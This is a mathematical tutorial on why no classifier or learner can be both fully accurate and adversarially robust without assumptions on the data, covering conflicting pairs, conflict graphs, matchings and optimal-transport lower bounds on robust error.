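# Why no learner can be both accurate and robust without assumptions on the data

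## What accuracy and robustness mean for a classifier

A classifier is accurate if it labels most new inputs correctly, and robust if it still does so after someone deliberately makes small changes to those inputs. Training a classifier to be robust usually makes it somewhat less accurate. Imperfect training may explain part of this loss, but for some data a loss is unavoidable. When two examples with different labels are close enough together, no classifier can label both correctly and also keep each label the same when the inputs change slightly. More data or a better algorithm cannot remove this conflict, because it comes from how close the examples are. Ruling it out requires an assumption about the data, most often that a gap separates the classes.

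### Classifiers, distributions and learners

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most of the theory needs only two labels, 0 and 1.

How good a classifier is depends on the inputs it receives. Theorists describe these inputs and their labels with a probability distribution over pairs (X, Y). The distribution determines how common each input x is and how likely its label is to be 1, written η(x) = Pr[Y = 1 | X = x]. In practice nobody knows the distribution, and people have only a sample from it, such as fifty thousand labelled photographs.

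A learner is a procedure that turns such a sample into a classifier. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, write this as h = A(S), where S is the sample, A is the learner and h is the classifier. The training procedure for a neural network is a learner, and the trained network, with its weights fixed, is a classifier. A learner may do better with a larger sample, but it still returns a classifier, so a limit that holds for every classifier also holds for every learner at any sample size.

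### Adversarial examples

The best-known case is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) worked out whether raising or lowering each number in the image would increase the error of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network. They then changed every number by 0.007 in the direction that increased the error. This is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and the altered copy looks the same as the original to a person. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

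*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for such inputs. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field further back, to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by changing a few words.

### Distance and the ε-ball

To reason about "slight" changes one needs a distance. An input is a list of d numbers, and a change to it is another list δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d). Two ways of measuring the size of δ dominate the literature:

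‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²)

‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, …, |δ_d|

The ℓ2 norm measures straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single number in the input. The perturbation radius ε is the largest distance an adversary may move an input before it reaches the classifier. The ε-ball around x, written B(x, ε), is the set of all points x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Robustness in one norm does not guarantee robustness in another, because the two norms can allow different changes to the input. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the two radii that the public leaderboard RobustBench uses for it, 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, with colour values running from 0 to 1. Under the ℓ∞ limit, an adversary can shift all 3,072 values by 8/255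 at once, which is an ℓ2 distance of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, far outside the ℓ2 ball. Under the ℓ2 limit, an adversary can change one colour value by half its range, which is outside the ℓ∞ ball, so neither ball contains the other.

Balls are only a stand-in for "changes that should make no difference". Rotating a photograph slightly makes no difference to what it shows, yet it can move the pixel values a long way. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, treat the right set of changes as a question for each application, and use norm balls because they are the common benchmark. (Some authors, Chowdhury and Urner among them, leave out points at distance exactly ε. This affects only borderline cases.)

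### Standard and robust error

The standard error of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels an unmodified example:

R(f) = Pr[ f(X) ≠ Y ]

Its robust error is the probability that it gives a wrong label somewhere in the ball around the example:

R_ε(f) = Pr[ f(x′) ≠ Y for some x′ in B(X, ε) ]

Standard accuracy and robust accuracy are one minus these. The second formula is a worst-case measure because the adversary may know f and look for points where it is wrong. A single such point in the ball makes the example a failure, however rare these points are. "Wrong" here means different from Y, the label of the example before the move. Another definition compares f(x′) with the true label of the moved point. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) counts only moves that leave a reference label unchanged.

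*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls a classifier "robust" at a point if its label is constant on the ball, whether or not that label is correct. A classifier that outputs 1 for every input is perfectly robust in this sense but may be useless. The paper calls a classifier "astute" at a point if the label is both constant on the ball and correct, so its "astuteness" is robust accuracy as defined above.

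Robust error is never below standard error. Every input lies in its own ball, so an example that f mislabels without an adversary also counts as a robust failure. The two errors are equal at ε = 0. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) call their difference the boundary error, which is the probability that f labels an example correctly but gives a different label to some input within distance ε of it.

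For example, suppose the inputs are single numbers and only 1, 2, 6 and 9 occur, each with probability 1/4. The input 1 has label 0, and the other three have label 1. Let ε = 1.5.

| Classifier | Standard error | Robust error | Inputs where it fails robustly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label 1 from 5 upward | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 and 6 |
| Label 1 from 1.5 upward | 0 | 1/2 | 1 and 2 |
| Always label 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

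With the cut at 5, the input 2 gets the wrong label. The input 6 gets the right one, but an adversary can change the label it gets by pushing it down to 4.5. Moving the cut to 1.5 corrects every standard mistake but doesn't change the robust error. The crude rule in the last row has the lowest robust error of the three. Its standard and robust errors are equal because it has no boundary for an adversary to push an input across.

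### The Bayes classifier and the robust Bayes classifier

A Bayes classifier has the lowest possible standard error for a given distribution. It gives each input its more likely label, so f(x) = 1 when η(x) is above 1/2 and f(x) = 0 when it is below. A robust Bayes classifier has the lowest possible robust error for a given distribution and ε. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) proves that such a classifier exists for any distribution and any norm, but it can't be found by choosing the label at each input separately. The label at a point x affects the robust error on every example within ε of x, so changing it to suit one example can cause an error on another. Frank (2024) starts from this difficulty in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*.

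In the four-point example, no Bayes classifier is also a robust Bayes classifier. A Bayes classifier here has zero standard error, so it gives inputs 1 and 2 different labels. Each of these inputs lies in the other's ball, so both count as robust errors, and the robust error is at least 1/2. Any other classifier mislabels at least one of the four inputs, so its robust error is at least 1/4. The rule "always label 1" attains 1/4 and is therefore a robust Bayes classifier.

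They can also differ when the data spread out smoothly. Take two classes whose inputs follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred at +1 for class 1 and −1 for class 0, and let only one example in five belong to class 1. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives both optimal classifiers for Gaussian classes of this kind, in any number of dimensions. On a line, with centres at ±μ and a proportion π of the examples in class 1, each is a cut, with label 1 above it:

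Bayes cut = q / (2μ), robust Bayes cut = q / (2(μ − ε)), where q = ln((1 − π)/π)

The second formula holds because the adversary can shift each bell curve a distance ε towards the other, so the best response is to solve the ordinary problem with centres at ±(μ − ε). The shifted curves overlap more, which makes it worth favouring the common class more strongly. With ε = 0.5, the cut moves from 0.69 for the Bayes classifier to 1.39 for the robust Bayes classifier, which raises the standard error from 11.2% to 13.7% and lowers the robust error from 20.8% to 18.6%. Once ε reaches μ, the robust Bayes classifier ignores the input and always predicts the common class. If the classes are equally frequent, q is zero and both cuts are at 0 for every ε below μ, so the same classifier minimises both errors, although its robust error is still higher than its standard error.

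Frank states the underlying condition for more general distributions on a line. Let p₁ and p₀ be the densities of the two classes, weighted by how common each class is. A Bayes boundary lies at a point a where p₁(a) = p₀(a). If the densities are continuous and the regions on either side of the boundary are wider than 2ε, a robust Bayes boundary with label 1 to its right lies at a point a where p₁(a + ε) = p₀(a − ε).

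For small ε, the robust Bayes boundary is close to the Bayes boundary. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, proved that the robust Bayes region lies within a constant times ε of the Bayes region when the Bayes boundary is smooth, and within a constant times √ε when it may have corners. They assume that one class overtakes the other at a steady rate across the boundary. Close boundaries do not guarantee a small robust error. In the equal-frequency Gaussian case the boundaries coincide, but the adversary still increases the error.

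Neither optimal classifier is necessarily unique. For instance, the labels at inputs that never occur don't affect standard error, but they can greatly affect robust error when those inputs lie within ε of ones that do occur. Frank also gives distributions on which several robust Bayes classifiers have different standard errors, so an apparent loss of accuracy can come partly from choosing one with a higher standard error than the others.

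### Deterministic and random labels

Labels are deterministic if the input determines the label, meaning η(x) is 0 or 1 at every input that occurs, as in the four-point example. Labels are random if some inputs can have either label. Suppose a blurred photograph is labeled "cat" with probability 0.7 and "dog" with probability 0.3. The best possible answer is "cat", which is wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes error is the average of this unavoidable error over all inputs, which is the mean of the smaller of η(X) and 1 − η(X). It was 11.2% in the Gaussian example, because the bell curves overlap and an input near the middle could have come from either one.

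A classifier with zero robust error also has zero standard error, so it can exist only if the input determines the label, except on a set of inputs with probability zero. This condition is not sufficient, because in the four-point example the Bayes error is 0 but every classifier has a robust error of at least 1/4.

### What is left when the distribution is known

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, separate what a learner can improve from what it cannot. Write f* for a Bayes classifier and g* for a robust Bayes classifier. The robust error of any classifier f is then a sum of three terms:

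R_ε(f) = R(f*) + [R_ε(g*) − R(f*)] + [R_ε(f) − R_ε(g*)]

The first term comes from randomness in the labels. The first bracket is the extra error that an adversary makes unavoidable, even for a learner that knows the distribution exactly. Only the last bracket depends on f, and therefore on the data, computing power and algorithm used to find it. For the Bayes classifier in the Gaussian example, the 20.8% splits into 11.2, 7.4 and 2.2 percentage points.

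Nobody can measure this split directly on real data. According to Bunzel, the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 has 93.6% standard and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% standard accuracy. The robust figure is the share of examples that survive a set of four attacks, so the true robust accuracy may be lower. Some of the gap in standard accuracy comes from weaker network designs rather than robustness. The leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models for this radius average 12.0 points below the best ordinary model, but 7.6 points below ordinary models of the same or a similar design. We can't tell from these numbers whether the remaining loss is a defect of training or a property of the photographs.

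That depends on the first two terms, which depend only on the distribution. If their sum is near zero, some classifier has robust error near zero. Its standard error is then also near zero, because standard error never exceeds robust error. For which distributions does such a classifier exist?

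## The argument from two nearby examples with different labels

Two examples are enough to rule out a classifier with zero robust error. Call them x₀, with label 0, and x₁, with label 1, and suppose that four statements hold:

1. Both examples occur with positive probability, p₀ and p₁.
2. Some point z lies within ε of both x₀ and x₁.
3. A classifier is robustly correct on an example only if it gives that example's label at every point of the ε-ball around it.
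4. A classifier gives each point exactly one label.

A classifier is robustly correct on x₀ only if it labels z as 0, and on x₁ only if it labels z as 1. It cannot do both, so it fails on at least one of the two examples, and its robust error is at least the smaller of p₀ and p₁.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, call such a pair "adversarially indistinguishable". The adversary can turn either example into z, and nobody who receives z can tell which it came from. They replace the ball with any set of possible changes, so the argument also covers an adversary who rotates photographs.

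For norm balls, the second statement is a condition on distance. If x₀ and x₁ are at most 2ε apart, their midpoint lies within ε of both, but if they are further apart, no point does. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a conflict as two examples with different labels that are at most 2ε apart.

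### The two thresholds, ε and 2ε

A classifier must give up some standard accuracy because of a single pair of conflicting examples only if the distance between them is ε or less.

If the distance is between ε and 2ε, the balls overlap, but neither example lies in the other's ball. A classifier can then label both examples correctly and give the whole overlap the label of the more common one. It fails to be robust only on the rarer example, and no classifier can do better. If the distance is ε or less, each example lies in the other's ball, so a classifier that labels both correctly is robust on neither.

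For example, let the input 0 have label 0 and probability 0.9, and let the input 0.3 have label 1 and probability 0.1. The table compares the most robust of the fully accurate classifiers with the classifier that always outputs 0.

| ε | Accurate: standard error | Accurate: robust error | Constant: standard error | Constant: robust error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
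| 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At ε = 0.1 the balls are disjoint, and a boundary at 0.15 gives zero standard error and zero robust error. At ε = 0.2 the balls overlap between 0.1 and 0.2. An adversary can then push either input across the boundary at 0.15, so the robust error is 1. A classifier that outputs 1 from 0.25 upward labels the whole ball around 0 correctly, and an adversary can fool it only on the rare input. It has the same robust error as the constant classifier and a lower standard error.

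At ε = 0.3 each input lies on the edge of the other's ball. Correcting the constant classifier's one mistake now raises the robust error from 0.1 to 1. (If the balls exclude their edges, this happens as soon as ε exceeds 0.3.)

The same ε threshold applies to any finite set of examples in which each input has one label. If no two examples with different labels lie within ε of each other, we can take a robust Bayes classifier and correct its label at every example it gets wrong. Each correction changes the label at a single point, and all examples within ε of that point share the corrected label, so the correction adds no robust errors. The corrected classifier has zero standard error and the lowest possible robust error.

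Chowdhury and Urner use two equally likely inputs with different labels, less than ε apart. Every accurate classifier has robust error 1 on them and a constant classifier has 1/2, so the Bayes classifier and the robust Bayes classifier disagree on half of the data. No learner can approach both the lowest standard error and the lowest robust error on this distribution, however large its sample. Chowdhury and Urner add that a radius only slightly too large for the data can produce the same disagreement. This is only partly right for two points at distance D, because the disagreement becomes possible when ε reaches D/2 but unavoidable only when ε reaches D. Between these radii, a constant classifier is a robust Bayes classifier, but so is an accurate classifier with a well-placed boundary.

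In smooth data there may be no such middle range. Frank shows that when two classes are equally common and each follows a bell curve, constant classifiers have the lowest robust error once ε reaches half the distance between the means. The curves overlap everywhere, so examples with different labels occur at every distance, including distances far below ε.

### Chains of examples

Examples with different labels can conflict even when they are far apart, if other examples connect them. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* that if the balls around the data join into one connected region, zero robust error is possible only when all the data have the same label.

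Suppose a classifier is robustly correct on every example. It then gives a single label throughout the ball around each example. Two overlapping balls share a point, so they must have the same label, and so must any ball that overlaps either of them. Repeating this step reaches every ball, so the classifier is constant on the whole region. If both labels occur in the data, it is wrong on at least one example.

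A chain that contains both labels has at least one conflicting pair, where the label changes between neighbours, but the robust error this forces may be tiny. Suppose a thousand equally likely inputs lie 0.3 apart on a line, the first five hundred with label 0 and the rest with label 1, and ε = 0.2. Each ball overlaps the next, but only the two inputs on either side of the label change conflict, so the lowest possible robust error is 0.001.

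The lowest achievable robust error can also reach 1/2, the maximum possible with two classes. A parity function labels a string of bits by whether the number of ones in certain chosen positions is odd or even. Flipping a bit in any of those positions changes the label, so if the adversary may flip one bit, the correct labelling has robust error 1, as Gourdeau and colleagues note. When all strings are equally likely, a constant classifier has robust error 1/2. No classifier does better, because the strings divide into pairs that differ only in one chosen position, and every classifier fails on at least one string in each pair.

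### One input with two labels

The two examples can be the same input if that input sometimes has label 0 and sometimes label 1. Then z can be the input itself, and the pair conflicts at every radius, including ε = 0. The smaller of p₀ and p₁ is therefore a lower bound on standard error as well. In the earlier example of the blurred photograph, this bound is the unavoidable 30% error.

If labels are random, the same input can appear with two different labels, which is a conflicting pair at distance zero. Zero robust error therefore requires deterministic labels. Chowdhury and Urner show that it also requires any two possible inputs with different labels to be at least 2ε apart, except in cases that have probability zero.

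### Pairs of probability zero

The bound is the smaller of p₀ and p₁, so it is zero if either example has probability zero. In continuous data, each individual input has probability zero, so the argument might seem uninformative.

Suppose x₀ and x₁ are less than 2ε apart, and that every neighbourhood of x₀ contains label-0 examples with positive probability, and every neighbourhood of x₁ contains label-1 examples with positive probability. Choose the two neighbourhoods so small that every point in one is within 2ε of every point in the other. A classifier that is robustly correct on even one label-0 example near x₀ cannot be robustly correct on any label-1 example near x₁. Every classifier therefore fails on all the examples in at least one of these groups, and each group has positive probability. The total robust error this forces depends on how much probability from one class can be paired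 with probability from the other, which Bhagoji and colleagues calculate as an optimal transport problem.

Two examples with different labels can conflict at a distance of exactly 2ε without raising the robust error. Suppose the inputs with label 0 are spread evenly from −1 to −ε, and those with label 1 from ε to 1. The inputs −ε and ε conflict because both can be moved to 0. A classifier with its boundary at 0 fails on only one of them, and that input has zero probability of being drawn, so the robust error is zero. Chowdhury and Urner prove in general, including for random labels, that the lowest possible robust error equals the lowest possible standard error exactly when, for some Bayes classifier, the probability of drawing an example within ε of a point it labels differently is zero.

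### A smaller perturbation radius

If ε is less than half the distance between two examples, no point z lies within ε of both. In the two-point example, a perfect classifier exists for any ε below 0.15.

If real data has no clean gap, one can look for a radius at which conflicts are rare. Chowdhury and Urner measure this with the margin rate, which gives, for each radius r, the probability that an example lies within r of a point that the Bayes classifier labels differently. If the margin rate at r = ε is 1%, the Bayes classifier's robust error is at most one percentage point above its standard error. A robust Bayes classifier's robust error is no higher than the Bayes classifier's, and its standard error cannot exceed its robust error. The Bayes classifier's robust error and the robust Bayes classifier's standard error are therefore each within one percentage point of the lowest possible.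 One can refine this idea by letting the radius vary across the data.

The radius ε describes what an adversary can do, so a smaller ε removes the mathematical conflict by assuming a weaker adversary. If an attacker can move inputs by 0.2, a classifier that is perfect at 0.1 may still fail against that attacker.

### Judging a moved input by its own true label

The third statement requires the classifier to give the original label throughout the ball, so if x₁ lies in the ball around x₀, a classifier that is robust on x₀ must mislabel x₁. Gourdeau and colleagues count this as a drawback of the definition, since even the correct labelling of every input can have positive robust error. They prefer to compare the classifier's output with the true label of the moved input. Under that definition, the correct labelling always has zero robust error, and the argument from two examples no longer works.

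Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, separates "relevant" perturbations, which change the true class, from "irrelevant" ones, which don't. The objection to requiring the old label after a relevant perturbation is strongest when the two examples are at most ε apart. An adversary can then turn one genuine example into the other, so insisting on the old label seems unreasonable. When the examples are between ε and 2ε apart, the points within ε of both may never occur as inputs, and the data don't determine their true labels.

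Robustness is also harder to measure under the alternative definition, which requires the true label of every input an adversary could produce, whereas the usual definition requires only the label of the original example. This is one reason the usual definition remains common, despite its odd consequences when examples with different labels are close together.

### Classifiers that may abstain

A classifier might also reject an input instead of labelling it. Such a classifier counts as robust on an example if it labels the unmodified input correctly and, everywhere else in the ball, either gives the right label or rejects. Rejecting an unmodified example has to count as an error, since otherwise a classifier could be perfect by rejecting everything.

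In the two-point example, let the classifier label 0 and 0.3 correctly and reject all other inputs. At ε = 0.2 it makes no errors of either kind, because neither input lies in the other's ball. At ε = 0.3 it fails on both, because an adversary can move each input onto the other. With rejection allowed, two examples therefore conflict only within distance ε of each other, rather than 2ε.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a rejecting classifier with a given robust error at radius ε exists exactly when an ordinary classifier with that robust error exists at radius ε/2. The ordinary classifier can be built from the rejecting one. It outputs the rejecting classifier's label wherever there is one. When the rejecting classifier rejects an input z, the ordinary classifier searches for a point within ε/2 of z that is not rejected and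 outputs that point's label. Suppose z came from an example x at most ε/2 away on which the rejecting classifier is robust. The search always succeeds, because x itself is not rejected. Any point it finds is within ε of x, so its label is correct.

For the other direction, an ordinary classifier can be modified to reject z whenever it labels some point within ε/2 of z differently from z. An unmodified example passes this test if the classifier is robust on it at radius ε/2. If z is within ε of such an example, their midpoint is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly, so z either gets the same label or is rejected.

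Turning a rejecting classifier into an ordinary one requires no extra training data, though the searches may take far too long to run. Tramèr used this conversion to check 14 published defences that detect adversarial examples. For 12 of them, the reported results implied an ordinary classifier far more robust than the best then known. Later tests broke many of these defences completely.

### Randomized classifiers

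Suppose the classifier chooses its label at random, giving z the label 1 with probability q. Assume that the adversary knows q but not the outcome of the draw. The classifier then errs on x₀ with probability at least q and on x₁ with probability at least 1 − q, so the pair contributes at least

p₀q + p₁(1 − q)

to the robust error. This is a weighted average of p₀ and p₁, so it is never below the smaller of them. Randomizing can shift errors from one example to the other, but it can't lower the bound.

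The same holds for all two-class data. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, prove that for every randomized two-class classifier, some deterministic one has a robust error at least as low. Each threshold t between 0 and 1 gives a deterministic classifier that outputs 1 wherever the randomized classifier's probability of label 1 exceeds t. The randomized classifier's robust error is the average of these classifiers' robust errors, so at least one of them does no worse.

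Earlier papers reached conflicting conclusions about randomization, partly because some results apply to all classifiers and others only to a limited class. In one example from the 2023 paper, no single classifier with a straight boundary has a robust error below 1/3, but choosing at random between two such classifiers lowers it to 1/4. Some deterministic classifier with a more complicated boundary does at least as well.

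With more than two classes, randomizing can reduce the lowest possible robust error. The 2025 paper by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues gives an example with five equally likely points in a ring. Each point has its own label, and each ball overlaps only the balls of its two neighbours. A deterministic classifier cannot be robustly correct on two neighbours, so it is robustly correct on at most two of the five points, and its robust error is at least 3/5. A randomized classifier can choose between the two competing labels with equal probability in each overlap, which makes it right at least half the time on every point and gives it a robust error of 1/2. On other distributions in the paper, the gain approaches 1/2. Randomizing still cannot bring the robust error to zero when examples conflict, because the probabilities of being right on any two conflicting examples add up to at most 1.

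### From "no classifier" to "no learner"

The bound holds for every classifier, including any that a learner returns. In the two-point example at ε = 0.2, a classifier learned from a billion examples has a robust error of at least 0.1, and so does one written by hand by someone who knows the exact probabilities.

A more flexible model doesn't help either, because the argument covers every function from inputs to labels. Morris and colleagues contrast their result for richer classifiers with other trade-offs, which arise because the available classifiers are too simple.

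The bound depends on the distribution, and for many distributions it is zero. But for any ε above zero, a distribution can consist of two equally likely inputs with different labels at distance ε from each other. Some classifier has zero standard error on this distribution, but every learner has robust error of at least 1/2, and a learner that returns a fully accurate classifier has robust error 1. A learner can therefore guarantee both accuracy and robustness only under an assumption that excludes such distributions.

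### How this differs from the no-free-lunch theorem

The classical no-free-lunch theorem also shows that no learner succeeds on every distribution, but there the failure comes from a lack of data. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) summarizes the theorem as the claim that every learner fails on some tasks where other learners succeed.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, discuss a standard textbook version of the theorem, in which the sample contains at most half as many examples as there are possible inputs. For every learner, there is a distribution on which its expected standard error is at least 1/4 but another learner has zero error. The proof, which *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) also outlines, averages over all possible labellings. All inputs are equally likely, and a fair coin decides each label. At least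 half of the inputs are missing from the sample, and the learner gets half of those wrong on average, so its average error is at least 1/4. Its expected error must therefore be at least 1/4 on some labelling. A learner that always outputs that labelling makes no mistakes on it.

The two results put the learner and the distribution in a different order:

- **No free lunch:** for every learner, there is a distribution on which it does badly and another learner does well.
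- **Conflicting pair:** there is a distribution on which every learner has high robust error.

More data or a correct assumption about how inputs relate to labels can fix a no-free-lunch failure. Sterkenburg and Grünwald interpret the theorem to mean that every learner working from data alone needs some such bias. Neither more data nor a correct assumption can remove the robust error caused by a conflicting pair. A learner that has seen only the input 0 has to guess the label of 0.3, and the correct guess is 1. Once it has seen both inputs, its standard error can be zero, but at ε = 0.2 its robust error is still at least 0.1.

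Liu tries to connect the two subjects by treating the perturbed inputs as a second distribution. Robust accuracy on the original data is then the same thing as standard accuracy, A₂, on the perturbed data. Write A₁ for standard accuracy on the original data and A* for the proportion of predictions that the perturbation leaves unchanged. Liu derives

A₂ = A₁(2A* − 1) + (1 − A*)

so if the perturbation changes more than half of the predictions, greater accuracy on the original data goes with lower accuracy on the perturbed data. For two classes, this formula holds only if correct and incorrect predictions are equally likely to change. It also treats the perturbation as fixed, whereas an adversary chooses one to suit the classifier, so two classifiers may face different second distributions. The formula therefore describes how one model's accuracy can vary between distributions, and it doesn't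 establish a limit on all classifiers.

Some conflicts between accuracy and robustness do arise from limited data. Zhang and colleagues study how fast a learner's excess error can shrink as the sample grows, on the worst distribution in a given family. They prove that, over a range of radii, no learner can achieve the best possible rate for both standard and robust error. Excess error is measured against the best classifier for each kind of error, so it adds to any error that conflicting pairs cause.

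## How much robust accuracy conflicting pairs cost

A single conflicting pair forces some robust error. Adding up the bounds from many pairs can overstate the total, because an example may belong to several pairs, and accepting an error on it resolves all of them. The lowest possible robust error is the smallest total probability of any set of examples whose removal leaves no conflicts. For two classes and a finite list of examples, standard algorithms find this set exactly.

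### The conflict graph

Suppose the data consist of finitely many examples in two classes, A and B. Two examples conflict if they have different labels and are at most 2ε apart. In *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) use the term conflict graph for the graph with a dot (vertex) for each example and a line (edge) between every two that conflict.

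No classifier is robustly correct on both ends of an edge, so the set of examples on which a classifier is robustly correct contains no edge. Conversely, for any edge-free set S, some classifier is robustly correct on all of S. This classifier outputs A at every point within ε of a class-A example in S, and B everywhere else. It is correct throughout the ball around each class-A example in S, and also throughout the ball around each class-B example in S, because that ball does not overlap any class-A example's ball.

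We can therefore search over sets of examples instead of classifiers. The lowest robust error is the total probability of the examples outside the most probable edge-free set. If all examples are equally likely, computing this error means finding the smallest set of examples that touches every edge.

### Counting errors with a matching

A matching is a set of edges, no two of which share an example. Every classifier makes a robust error on at least one example in each edge of a matching. These examples are all different, so the classifier makes at least as many robust errors as the matching has edges.

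Dénes König proved that if a graph's vertices fall into two groups, with edges only between the groups, the number of edges in the largest matching equals the number of vertices in the smallest set that touches every edge. A two-class conflict graph has this form, so its largest matching gives the exact answer.

The proof also shows which examples to give up. We take a largest matching and start from every unmatched class-A example. We move to class B along any edge and back to class A only along matching edges, until we reach no new examples. We then give up the class-B examples we reached and the class-A examples we did not reach.

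This removes every conflict, because any edge from a reached class-A example leads to a reached class-B example. It also gives up no more examples than the matching has edges:

- Every class-A example given up has a partner, since the search started from all those without one.
- Every class-B example given up has a partner too. If the search reached one without a partner, swapping the matching and non-matching edges along the route would produce a larger matching.
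- No two partners are both given up, because reaching the class-B partner means reaching the class-A partner next.

### An example with six points

Suppose ε = 1 and six equally likely examples lie on a line, with class A at 0, 3 and 10 and class B at 1.5, 4 and 14. Three pairs conflict: 0 with 1.5, 1.5 with 3, and 3 with 4. The examples at 10 and 14 conflict with no others.

The largest matching pairs 0 with 1.5 and 3 with 4, so every classifier makes at least 2 robust errors on the six examples, and some classifier makes exactly 2. To find one, we start the search from 10, the only class-A example without a partner. Since 10 has no edges, the search ends there, and we accept robust errors on 0 and 3. The classifier in the first row of the table is robustly correct on the other four examples.

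| Where the classifier outputs A | Correct on clean data | Robustly correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 9 to 11 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Below 0.5, and from 9 to 11 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Below 0.5, from 2.6 to 3.5, and from 9 to 11 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The classifier in the second row corrects the label of 0 without losing any robust accuracy, because 0 lies outside the ball around 1.5. Correcting 3 as well lowers robust accuracy. The examples at 3 and 4 are exactly ε apart, so a classifier that labels both correctly is robust on neither. It is also not robust on at least one of 0 and 1.5, so it is robust on at most 3 of the 6 examples. A classifier with the minimum of 2 robust errors therefore labels at most 5 of the 6 clean examples correctly.

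The adversary can also use the matching to attack, by moving 0 and 1.5 to 0.75, and 3 and 4 to 3.5. Any label the classifier gives one of these points is wrong for one of the two examples moved there, so the adversary can force both errors without knowing anything about the classifier.

### Unequal probabilities and samples

When the examples are not equally likely, we assign each edge an amount of probability so that the amounts on the edges at each example add up to no more than that example's probability. The largest possible total across all edges equals the lowest robust error. In the earlier two-point example, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the single edge can get at most 0.1, which is the minimum error found before.

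Bhagoji and colleagues applied this method to image datasets in their 2019 paper on optimal transport. For k examples in each class, they filled a k-by-k table with 0 for each conflicting pair and 1 for every other pair, then used a standard routine to find the one-to-one pairing of the two classes with the smallest total. The same graph can also be used to remove conflicting examples from a training set before learning.

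The lowest robust error on a sample is, on average, no higher than the lowest on the whole distribution, because the best classifier for a sample can fit chance patterns in it. Suppose a coin flip decides each label and the inputs are spread thinly over a high-dimensional space. A sample may then contain no two examples within 2ε of each other, so its lowest robust error is zero, even though every classifier has an error of 1/2 on the distribution.

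### From matching to optimal transport

When the inputs are continuous, we pair off probability instead of individual examples. Optimal transport is the theory of doing this at the lowest total cost. If one class is a pile of earth and the other is a hole of the same volume, a transport plan, or coupling, specifies how much earth goes from each place in the pile to each place in the hole. Given a cost for each trip, the optimal transport cost is the lowest total cost of any plan.

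For robust error, a trip is free if its two ends conflict, and otherwise costs 1 per unit of probability. Write C for the cheapest total cost when each class has one unit to move. With norm balls,

C = the smallest possible value of Pr[ ‖X₀ − X₁‖ > 2ε ]

where X₀ comes from class 0, X₁ comes from class 1, and the plan decides how they are paired. If the classes are equally common,

lowest robust error = (1 − C) / 2

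The 2019 paper by Bhagoji and colleagues proves this formula for very general sets of possible changes. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives a shorter proof for distance-based changes. In the six-point example, the optimal plan sends 0 to 1.5 and 3 to 4, which adds nothing to C, and 10 to 14, which adds 1/3. So C = 1/3, and the lowest robust error is again 1/3.

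At ε = 0, only moves between identical inputs have zero cost, and the formula gives the Bayes error. As ε grows, more moves have zero cost, so C falls and the lowest robust error rises. Pydi and Jog show that C reaches zero exactly when some plan moves all of one class onto the other without moving anything further than 2ε. Every classifier then has a robust error of at least 1/2, which is no better than random guessing.

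*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) describes transport costs of this kind using partial plans, which move only the probability mass that can be moved at zero cost. Such a plan can move at most 1 − C, and this maximum is the continuous version of the size of the largest matching.

### Why the formula holds

Half of the argument is short. Take any plan and any classifier, and let a and b be the shares of class 0 and class 1 on which the classifier is robustly correct. The plan pairs each bit of class 0 with a bit of class 1. The classifier is robustly correct on at most one member of a conflicting pair and at most two members of any other pair. Averaging over all pairs gives

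a + b ≤ 1 + cost of the plan

The robust error is 1 − (a + b)/2, so it is at least (1 − cost)/2. Any plan therefore gives a lower bound on every classifier's robust error, and the plan with the lowest cost gives the highest bound.

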